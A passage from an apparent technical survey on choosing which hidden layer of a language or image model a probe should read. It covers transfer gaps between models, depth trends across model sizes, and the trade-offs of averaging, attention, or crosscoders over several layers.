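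A linear probe could still fail to detect a planet that the model encodes non-linearly. To check for this, the researcher could copy the whole early state at "Sun" from the Venus prompt into the Mars prompt, and block later attention to "fourth" so that the model could not recompute Mars. If the answers still did not change to Venus, the early state probably did not contain the planet in a form the model could use.

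## Why the best layer changes with the model, the task and the position

The layer where a probe reads a piece of information best can differ between models, tasks and token positions, even when every layer contains that information. Reusing a layer from earlier work may therefore lower the probe's accuracy. The size of the drop depends on how far the best layer has moved and how much accuracy varies from layer to layer.

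### The transfer gap

Suppose a researcher selects layer ℓ_A in setting A, where a setting is a combination of model, task, token position and measuring method. The transfer gap to setting B is

gap(A → B) = max_ℓ s_B(ℓ) − s_B(ℓ_A),

where s_B(ℓ) is the score at layer ℓ in setting B. If the two models have different numbers of layers, the researcher uses the layer of B nearest to the same relative depth. Here are invented accuracies, in per cent, for four models:

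| Relative depth | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 | 81 | 85 | 84 | 83 | 80 | 74 |
| Model 2 | 65 | 75 | 82 | 83 | 84 | 82 | 77 |
| Model 3 | 55 | 62 | 86 | 64 | 58 | 55 | 54 |
| Model 4 | 54 | 55 | 58 | 65 | 87 | 63 | 57 |

Models 1 and 2 have broad plateaus, so using Model 1's best depth in Model 2 lowers the score by only 84 − 82 = 2 points. Models 3 and 4 have narrow peaks, and using Model 3's best depth in Model 4 lowers the score by 87 − 58 = 29 points, although the peaks in both pairs are 20 percentage points of depth apart. The drop also depends on the direction of transfer. Using Model 4's best depth in Model 1 lowers the score by 2 points, while using Model 1's best depth in Model 4 lowers it by 29.

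When scores are noisy, this formula overstates the loss, because luck inflates the best score in B. A better method is to choose B's best layer on validation data and compare the two layers on test data.

The gap applies when the researcher trains a new probe in setting B. Reusing an existing probe is much harder. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained linear probes on two question sets to detect wrong answers from the hidden states of Gemma 3 12B, then tested them on a third. The AUROC scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A new probe at the same layer might have worked well, so this failure doesn't show that the layer was wrong.

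### Relative depth or distance from the end

There are two natural ways to predict the best layer in a deeper model from the best layer in a shallower one. If the deeper model spreads the same stages of computation over more layers, the best layer should stay at the same relative depth. If a fixed number of layers at the end handles the output, the best layer should stay at the same distance from the last layer.

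*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) gives the best layer for seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on a truthfulness task, using a linear probe on the last token and 100,000 labels:

| Model size | Number of layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 67% | 8 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 64% | 10 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 75% | 9 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 68% | 9 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 65% | 17 |
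| 32B | 64 | 45 | 70% | 19 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 80% | 16 |

Relative depth predicts the best layer better than distance from the end does here. Choosing the layer at 70% of the model's depth would miss the best layer by 2.4 layers on average, compared with 4.1 for choosing the layer 13 from the end. The 70% rule does worst in the largest model, where its choice is eight layers too early. Using the last layer instead of the best one raises probe error less as models get larger, from 0.084 in the smallest model to 0.018 in the largest.

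Mrykhin and Malykh came to the opposite conclusion with three sizes of Qwen3. They looked for the layer that best predicts wrong answers, either just before the model starts its answer or at the second-last token, after it has processed the answer. These are the median best layers over three question sets:

| Model size | Number of layers | Best layer before the answer | Best layer after the answer |
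|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 28 | 19 (68%, 9 from the end) | 19 (68%, 9 from the end) |
| 8B | 36 | 25 (69%, 11 from the end) | 25 (69%, 11 from the end) |
| 32B | 64 | 53 (83%, 11 from the end) | 57 (89%, 7 from the end) |

The distance from the end looks steadier, but each median comes from only three question sets. When Mrykhin and Malykh grouped the results by question set, the median distance ranged from 3 to 15 layers. One of the nine combinations of model and question set is also nearly useless for finding a best layer. The smallest model's linear probe scored 0.514 on medical questions, so noise could easily have determined which layer scored highest.

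In both model families, the best layer was at a greater relative depth in the largest model than in any of the smaller ones. Choosing a layer for a very large model from sweeps of small ones would therefore be risky.

Comparing models of different sizes also requires testing the same number of layers in each. Acharya and colleagues first tested every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances of a high maximum score. When they switched to twelve evenly spaced layers per model, the excess from choosing the maximum did not consistently increase with model depth.

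### Architecture and training objective

*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of designs, covering 25 mostly small models and 13 datasets of classification, sentence pairs, sentence similarity and multiple-choice questions. Each run is one combination of model, dataset, readout and probe type, averaged over three seeds. A readout is a way of getting one vector from a text, such as taking the last token's vector or averaging the vectors of all the tokens.

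| Type of model | Runs | Median depth of the best layer | Range of the middle half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder–decoder, such as T5 | 120 | 17% | 8–83% |
| Decoder (left to right), such as GPT-2 | 48 | 54% | 33–69% |
| State-space (Mamba-130M only) | 8 | 67% | 62–71% |
| Encoder, such as BERT | 399 | 73% | 48–92% |
| Sentence encoder | 42 | 92% | 67–100% |

The decoders did only multiple-choice questions, while the main evaluation of encoders covered the other three kinds of task. The difference between 54% and 73% could therefore come at least partly from the tasks rather than the architecture.

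Half of the decoder runs also have a more basic problem, because Batra and colleagues label their readout "CLS token", after a marker that BERT places at the start of a text and that GPT-style models don't have. If the probe read the first token instead, that token's state could contain nothing about the rest of the question, because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The layer curve would then be flat apart from noise. In all 24 of these runs, some layer in the first third of the model came within 0.01 of the best score, which fits this explanation.

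A comparison among T5 models gives better evidence about training. Three of them (T5-v1.1, Flan-T5 and ByT5) learned by restoring missing stretches of text. Sentence-T5 and Instructor also build on T5, but had further contrastive training, which moves the vectors of related texts closer together. These are the median depths of the best layer:

| Training | Classification, average of all tokens | Classification, last token | Multiple choice, last token |
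|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring missing text | 8% | 8% | 38% |
| Further contrastive training | 8% | 83% | 79% |

When the last token is the readout, the best layer is around the first in models without contrastive training and near the end in models with it. The best layer does not shift when the readout is the average of all tokens. The models differ in other ways too, but such a large last-token difference on the same kind of task probably reflects training.

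The 8% for averaged tokens in the contrastive models is odd, because both models normally use the average of their last-layer states as the text's embedding, and contrastive training should have made this readout work well. The way Batra and colleagues trained the probes, with a fixed learning rate and at most 20 passes through the data, may explain it. Unless they first rescaled the states, a layer whose states have small values could score badly because its probe had not finished learning.

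Mamba's best layers fall well within the range for encoders, so these results don't suggest that a state-space design by itself changes which layer is best. Eight runs of one model are very little evidence, though.

Relative depth is ambiguous in looped models. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, so it reaches layer 24, halfway through the layers, after 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% of its 192 steps. A layer number would therefore not identify one state without the pass number.

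In a mixture-of-experts model, the best layer might differ between tokens because two tokens at the same depth may have passed through different weights. Each expert layer has several feed-forward networks and sends each token through only a few of them. None of the 25 models Batra and colleagues studied is a mixture-of-experts model, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### Fine-tuning and unfamiliar data

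Fine-tuning can move the best layer towards the end, at least in image models. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed a pretrained model before and after fine-tuning it on a new set of images. When these images differed a lot from the pretraining data, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers before fine-tuning, but rose all the way to the last layers afterwards. One would expect this if fine-tuning adapts the last layers to the new task.

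The evidence on whether further training moves the best layer in language models is mixed. Nepal and colleagues removed layers to find which ones were critical for mathematics, and these were the same before and after further training. Skean and colleagues report that fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning changed the entropy of the middle layers, but that doesn't necessarily change which layer a probe works best on. The T5 comparison is the clearest sign of a shift, and in that case the further training changed what the model's output was for.

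Changing only the test data can also change which layer is best. Odonnat and colleagues trained classifiers on hidden states from clean photographs and tested them on versions with blur, noise, snow or altered contrast. On average over 15 image models, the best layer came earlier as the damage got worse. A layer selected on clean validation data would be too late for the damaged images.

The best layer could also depend on the language, but the benchmark that Odonnat and colleagues used for text models averages over tasks in 31 languages, which hides any differences between them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an example that suggests how a difference could arise. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the lens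 vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". A probe for the meaning might therefore work best at a different layer from a probe for the Chinese word.

### Tasks and token positions

Which tokens the probe reads can matter as much as the task. Batra and colleagues found the best layer in the first third of the model in 61% of the classification runs that averaged all the tokens, but in only 23% of the 143 classification runs that used a single token. An average of early states works much like a list of the words in a text, which is often enough to tell a sports report from a business report. A single token can represent the whole text only after attention has gathered information from the other tokens into it.

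On multiple-choice questions, the best layers were spread almost evenly over the first, middle and last thirds of the models. Noise would produce the same pattern if scores barely differed between layers. Judging from the figures for the selection method of Batra and colleagues, the best layer beat the last by only about 1.2 points on these questions, compared with about 11 points on sentence similarity. The best layer on multiple-choice questions is therefore uncertain, but using a different one lowers the score only slightly.

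The best depth also differed between the question sets of Mrykhin and Malykh, even though the probe's task was always to detect wrong answers. When the probe read the state before the answer, the median best depth was 58% for trivia, 69% for school mathematics and 83% for medical questions. When it read the state after the answer, the medians were 68%, 69% and 89%. Moving the probe to the later token therefore changed the median by at most ten percentage points, while the medians for trivia and medical questions differed by more than twenty at both positions.

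Ma and colleagues plotted Sharedness Gain by layer and token position and found low gains at early positions and higher gains at middle ones. They attribute the low early gains to the model not yet having combined the parts of the prefix into a compact state. At an early token, the model also hasn't processed the whole description, and no choice of layer can make up for the missing text.

In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, a study for ICML 2026, Bouwens trained 128 linear probes on four instruction-tuned models to tell which of 16 task categories a prompt belongs to. The probes could identify some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, at earlier layers than others. The order was broadly similar across models, but the late layers differed. Accuracy dropped there in Mistral-7B, while confidence was more concentrated in Llama-8B. A late layer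 chosen for Llama could therefore do worse in Mistral.

The study has only 215 prompts, or about 13 per category. Even if every prompt serves as a test example once, one prompt changes a category's accuracy by more than seven points. If a fifth of the prompts form a separate test set, each category has two or three of them, and one prompt changes its accuracy by 33 to 50 points. Prompts in one category may also share words, such as "north" in navigation, which a probe could detect in early layers without detecting any reasoning.

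The exact order of the categories depended heavily on how Bouwens prepared the hidden states. By default, he rescaled each number by its mean and standard deviation. The resulting order had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the order from the raw states, and 0.101 with the order from states scaled to the same length. With 16 categories, the study also had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between models only if the true value was about 0.65 or more. Bouwens therefore reports only whether a category becomes readable in the early, middle or late layers, which is about as much detail as these data can support.

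### One calculation at several depths

Within one prompt, different steps of the same calculation can have different best layers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly. They then followed three numbers through the Jacobian lens at the last token of the prompt, with depth on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Number | Role in the calculation | Depth at which it leads the readout |
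|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 + 17 | about 71 |
| 42 | 21 × 2 | about 79 |
| 49 | 42 + 7 | only in the final layers |

None of the three numbers appeared in the readout in roughly the first third of the model. They then rose together and separated only at around 71, so the model may represent several of them at once. Activation patching gave the same order and depths, so the sequence is unlikely to be an artefact of the lens. The best layer for "the calculation" therefore depends on which number the researcher chooses as the label. The best layer for 21 might be too early for 49, and 21 might no longer appear by the best layer for 49.

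Gurnee and colleagues found support for the same order of steps in a test of 50 questions, each with an unspoken intermediate step. One question asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across all the questions, such swaps made the answer for the swapped-in concept the top prediction in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5.

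They also swapped the answers themselves, to check whether the "spider" swap worked only because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8". If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The swap of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier (the median for successful trials). If this means 17% of the model's depth, it would be almost five layers in a 28-layer model.

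The useful depth can also change with the instruction, even when the concept stays the same. In another example, the model needed the early lens vectors for a concept to avoid mentioning it, but only the late ones to name it. A researcher who chose a layer using the naming task would have missed the layers that matter for avoiding the concept.

### When relative depth carries over

Batra and colleagues conclude that "no fixed depth rule transfers", but their main comparison includes only one fixed rule, using the last layer. They compare it with an index that picks a layer from the geometry of a model's unlabelled states. For encoders, the best layer was on average 3.0 points better than the last, and the index gained 1.2 of those points. For decoders, the index gained 0.1 of a possible 1.6 points. A fixed rule such as "use 70% of the depth" might have done as well as the index.

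Odonnat and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on three sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. They trained linear probes on averaged token states for 24 classification tasks. The best depth was around 70% of the way through the Qwen models and near 50% in the other two families, and it was fairly stable across sizes.

They also looked inside each layer. The best place to read was usually the output of the second normalisation step, which rescales each token's state between attention and the feed-forward network. Always reading this output at 60% of the depth gave the following results, in percentage points above the last layer's residual stream:

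| Model | Residual stream at 60% | Normalised state at 60% | Best layer and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.7 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | −1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

For the normalised state, the transfer gap is at most about 0.7 points, and the rule recovers 86% of the possible gain on average. The residual stream at the same depth does much worse. Normalisation may help by stopping tokens with very long vectors from dominating the average. Moving the probe within a layer improved results more than moving the residual-stream probe from the last layer to 60% of the depth.

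The 86% is probably somewhat optimistic, because Odonnat and colleagues chose both the depth and the normalised state after seeing the results for these same nine models. If they had worked only with Llama and Gemma, they would probably have chosen a depth of about 50%, well below the best depth for Qwen. The scores are also averages over 24 tasks, which can hide larger gaps on some of them. The rule did not improve on the last layer in 22% of the combinations of model and task. Leaving out one model family at a time when setting the rule would give a fairer estimate.

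A smaller study, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), avoids the problem of choosing the depth afterwards. It compares the layer used for its main results with the best layer from a full sweep, for three concepts, including truthfulness and sentiment, in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. The largest gap in AUROC was 0.006, as for truthfulness in Qwen, where the score was 0.961 at the layer used and 0.967 at the best one. For each model and concept, scores varied by at most 0.04 across layers from three-eighths of the depth onwards, so almost any layer in that range would have been acceptable.

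The best layer therefore seems to transfer well between related models when the task, the token position and the type of probe stay the same, particularly if the curve has a broad plateau. The Qwen2.5 results also fit this. The best layer for truthfulness in the 1.5B model was layer 18, next to the layer 19 that Ma and colleagues selected for a very different score.

Ma and colleagues provide much less evidence about transfer between families. For the four other models, they report only that the Sharedness Gain was positive, which does not show which layer is best. Their preprint contains only one layer curve, so there is no second peak to compare with layer 19, even for Llama-3-8B.

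In the study by Odonnat and colleagues, Llama's best depth for classification was about 20 percentage points lower than Qwen's. If Sharedness Gain shifted by the same amount, Qwen's plateau at 57–82% of the depth would become 37–62% in Llama. Layer 22 of Llama-3-8B, the equivalent of Qwen's layer 19, would then lie outside the plateau. The two measures may behave quite differently, so only a sweep of Llama-3-8B can show whether this happens.

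## Reading several layers instead of one

Reading from one fixed layer works poorly when the best layer differs between tasks and accuracy drops quickly away from it. A researcher can instead choose a layer for each task, learn a weighted sum of all the layers, make those weights depend on the input, or train one dictionary of features across layers.

### Choosing the layer again for each task

The simplest change is to run a new layer sweep on labelled examples from the new task. The probe still maps one hidden state to one prediction, but the layer may differ from task to task.

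Studies of truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, differ widely in the layers they select. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) selected layer 12, where the average states of true and false statements differed most relative to the spread within each group. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), a probe did best near layer 14 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu et al., 2026) most often selected layers 13, 21 and 28 on three other datasets. It read single attention heads instead of the residual stream, which may explain some of the difference from the other two studies, but its own three layers also span almost half the network.

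Choosing the layer again helps only if the validation examples resemble the intended use. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using layers from 18 to 36. For two of the probes, the researchers had first picked layers 4 and 5 using ordinary validation, so they used role-play examples to choose later layers instead. At its new layer, one of these probes had an AUROC of 0.956 on one test and 0.000 on another, where it ranked every pair of examples in the wrong order. It probably learned something that accompanies lying in some data and honesty in other data, and moving it to another layer may not fix this.

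### A weighted sum of layers

In 2018, Peters and colleagues, who introduced ELMo, let each task learn its own mixture of layers:

ELMo_task = γ Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ, for j = 0 to L.

Here hⱼ is the state of one token at layer j, with the embedding as layer 0. The weights sⱼ are positive and add up to 1, and γ rescales the result. The formula combines the states from all layers into one vector, the same size as a single layer's state, for the task's own model to use. Tenney and colleagues used the same kind of mixture to locate linguistic information in BERT.

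A linear probe on this sum has to read every layer along the same direction, because w · Σ sⱼhⱼ = Σ sⱼ(w · hⱼ). If the model represents a property differently at different depths, it may work better to give each layer its own probe and combine the scores. Guo and colleagues did this for truthfulness. In each layer they trained a linear probe on the output of one attention head at the last token of the prompt, and then they averaged the scores of all the layers with equal weights. They compared this average with the single layer that did best on the training data, and with weights fitted by Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method that takes account of how the layers' errors correlate. These are the AUROC scores on held-out statements, multiplied by 100 and averaged over six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters:

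| Dataset | Selected single layer | Equal average of all layers | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueFalse | 96.71 | 97.50 | 97.46 |
| HaluEval2 | 81.33 | 83.13 | 83.06 |
| HELM | 84.44 | 88.45 | 88.33 |

The equal average beat the single layer in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.55 to 5.15 points. Unstable layer selection doesn't explain all of this gain, because on HELM the procedure chose the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B in all five folds and averaging still gained 3.2 points.

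Averaging can help even if every layer holds the same information, because some of the errors cancel. If each layer's score has a shared error with variance σ² and an independent error with variance τ², the average over m layers has an error variance of σ² + τ²/m. With σ² = 0.8, τ² = 0.2 and 32 equally good layers, the variance falls from 1 to 0.806, and the signal-to-noise ratio rises by 11%. Guo and colleagues measured the same average rise. Their layers were not equally good, so the match doesn't give the true proportions of shared and independent error, but it suggests that most of the error is shared.

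The fitted weights brought almost no further gain and needed much more data. Fisher's method has to estimate m(m + 1)/2 variances and covariances for m layers, or 2,080 for 64 layers. With a sixteenth of the training data, the fitted weights did worse than the equal average in every combination, by up to 9.2 points. Regularising them removed most of this loss, largely by moving them closer to equal weights.

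The gain on HELM may be partly due to a weak baseline. When Guo and colleagues read the whole residual stream instead of one head per layer, the all-layer average on HELM improved by 1.8 to 2.3 points in the five models they tested. A single-layer probe would probably have improved too, perhaps by more.

*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports similar gains from combining layers, 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points over the best single layer. It attributes the gains to complementary information, with syntax in the early layers, facts in the middle layers and preparation for output in the last layers. That may be right, but gains of the same size could also come from errors in different layers cancelling out.

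### Attention over layers

A learned sum uses the same weights for every input. Attention over layers computes new weights each time. *OmniFusion* (2025), which describes a translation system built on a multimodal model, does this for each token with the first, middle and last layers. It forms a query q from the mean of the three states, scores each layer by its inner product with the query, and adds up the states:

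output = Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ, where a = softmax(q · h_first, q · h_middle, q · h_last).

If the three scores for a token are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Another token with scores of 0, 1 and 2 gets the same weights in reverse, whereas a fixed sum would use the same weights for both tokens. As before, the weighted sum combines several states into one vector.

The best-documented gains from reading several layers come from image models. Attentive Layer Fusion, the method in *Revealing Task-Dependent Layer Relevance via Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion* (Morik, Ciernik and colleagues, 2026), uses attention to combine two summary vectors from every layer into one vector for a classifier. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond the Final Layer* (Ciernik, Morik and colleagues, 2026), reports an average gain of 5.54 percentage points over a linear probe on the last layer, across 20 datasets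 and nine models. Applying the same attention to the last layer alone gained about 1.8 points, so the other layers contributed roughly 3.7. The study does not compare the method with the best single layer, which would be a harder test. A linear classifier trained on all the layers' vectors joined end to end gained 3.8 points on average but lost accuracy on four datasets.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Visual Target Matters*, do make that comparison. They train a decoder to match a recording of brain activity to the image the person saw, out of 200 candidates. The recordings are electrical (EEG) or magnetic (MEG), and the decoder is tested either on people in its training data or on new people, which makes four settings. They chose one intermediate layer of an image model in the first setting and reused it in the other three. It beat the last layer in all four. Their own method,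 which uses attention over 24 layers, added more:

| Setting | Reused intermediate layer | Attention over layers | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, same people | 67.3% | 84.8% | 17.5 |
| EEG, new people | 15.0% | 22.4% | 7.4 |
| MEG, same people | 34.8% | 46.0% | 11.2 |
| MEG, new people | 2.8% | 4.0% | 1.2 |

Much of the largest gain, 17.5 points in the first setting, came from the extra machinery rather than the extra layers. The full method scored 79.2% there when given 24 copies of the best layer, so the other layers added 5.6 points. A plain average of the layers came within 2.7 points of the full method in every setting. In the last setting, that setting's best layer scored 4.4%, slightly more than the full method, but scores this low are too noisy to show which is better.

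### Dictionaries trained across layers

A dictionary breaks hidden states into many features that researchers can inspect or use for several tasks. Training one for each layer is wasteful because separate dictionaries can learn the same feature repeatedly, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. This happens because whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it.

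A crosscoder learns one set of features for several layers. The states x₁ to x_L of one token go in. Out come a sparse list of feature values, z, and a reconstruction of every layer's state:

z = S(ReLU(Σ_ℓ E_ℓᵀx_ℓ + b)), x̂_ℓ = D_ℓz + b_ℓ.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and S keeps only the largest values. Each layer has its own encoder E_ℓ and decoder D_ℓ, but all layers share z. In the version above, every layer contributes to z. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes a causal version, in which features for a given layer may use only that layer and earlier ones.

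Features in a list shared across layers may still depend on only a few of those layers. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of each of four language models. They blanked out one layer's input at a time, measured how much each feature changed, and divided the sum of these changes by the largest one. The result is 1 if a feature depends on one layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. The average was about 2, although the same calculation on the decoder weights gave more than 7. In probing tests, these crosscoders did worse than sparse autoencoders trained on one layer at a time.

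Demou and colleagues then built each feature's weights from patterns shared across layers. They also randomly hid layers during training, so that a feature relying on one layer would fail whenever that layer was missing. These changes raised the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by 10 to 30 points over standard crosscoders, and above that of the single-layer autoencoders. A dictionary that covers several layers can therefore beat a single-layer one, but joint training was not enough without these changes.

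A cross-layer transcoder reproduces what the feed-forward networks compute. The input x_ℓ of each feed-forward network goes in and becomes a sparse list of features a_ℓ. Features from one layer can then contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k W_{k→ℓ} a_k, for k = 1 to ℓ.

Researchers use these features to trace how a model reaches an answer. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained such transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. With ten active features per layer, the transcoder failed to reproduce over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19, compared with under 4% in the last layer. When it could distribute the same total of 360 features freely across layers, layer 16 received 14.4 on average and layer 36 only 0.9, but the average error fell only from 27.6% to 27.1%. The features are least complete near the middle of the network,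 where probes often do well. But they are missing part of what each feed-forward network adds, and the full hidden state may still contain the information a probe needs.

### What the extra layers cost

The number of weights to fit grows enormously from one design to the next. These figures are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 28 layers and states of 1,536 numbers. The first four rows predict a yes/no property, and the last two use 16,384 features:

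| Reader | What goes in | What comes out | Weights to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer | 1 state | 1 score | 1,537 |
| Probe on a weighted sum | 28 states and the embedding | 1 score | 1,567 |
| Average of separate probes | 28 states | 1 score | 43,036 |
| Attention, as in Attentive Layer Fusion | 28 states | 1 score | about 19 million |
| Crosscoder | 28 states | 16,384 feature values and 28 reconstructed states | about 1.4 billion |
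| Cross-layer transcoder, 16,384 features per layer | 28 feed-forward inputs | 28 lists of feature values and 28 reconstructed outputs | about 11 billion |

By the same calculation, the transcoder of Zhuo and colleagues has about 94 billion weights, for a language model with 8 billion. Researchers can train dictionaries on unlabelled text, which is plentiful, but attention has to learn its weights from labelled examples. On a set of medical images, attention over layers gained 2.9 points while the plain linear classifier gained 5.3, and Ciernik and colleagues suspect overfitting.

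Reading more layers also takes more storage and running time. At 16 bits per number, storing one token's state from each of 100,000 prompts takes 0.3 gigabytes for one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 8.6 gigabytes for all 28. If the model's answer isn't needed, a monitor that reads only layer 19 can stop the model there and skip the remaining third of the layers.

The learned weights are poor evidence about which layer matters. If layers 10 and 20 both contain a feature in the same form, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same prediction as 0.1 and 0.9. A layer's contribution also depends on the length of its state vector, so a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 100 contributes more than a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 10. Like probe scores, the weights don't show which layer the model itself uses.

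All of these designs still require refitting the reader for a new model, and sometimes for another training run of the same model. The Jacobian lens also needs a new averaged map for every layer of every model.

### When one layer is enough

For one task on one model, a single layer is often good enough if the layer curve has a broad plateau and the researcher selects the layer on separate data. On TrueFalse, where single layers already scored about 97, averaging all the layers never gained more than about one point. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, the best single-layer probe scored at least 0.367 AUROC higher than detectors that compare several sampled answers, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Reporting the highest point of each layer curve may have inflated the probe's scores a little, but not nearly enough to explain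 that gap.

Reading several layers is more useful when the same reader must handle tasks with different best layers, or when the selected layer keeps changing between folds. Averaging separate probes with equal weights is a sensible first choice, because a layer sweep already produces all the probes it needs. The researcher can compare this average with the best single layer on validation data with almost no extra computation, and adopt learned weights or attention only if they do better than the average on that data.
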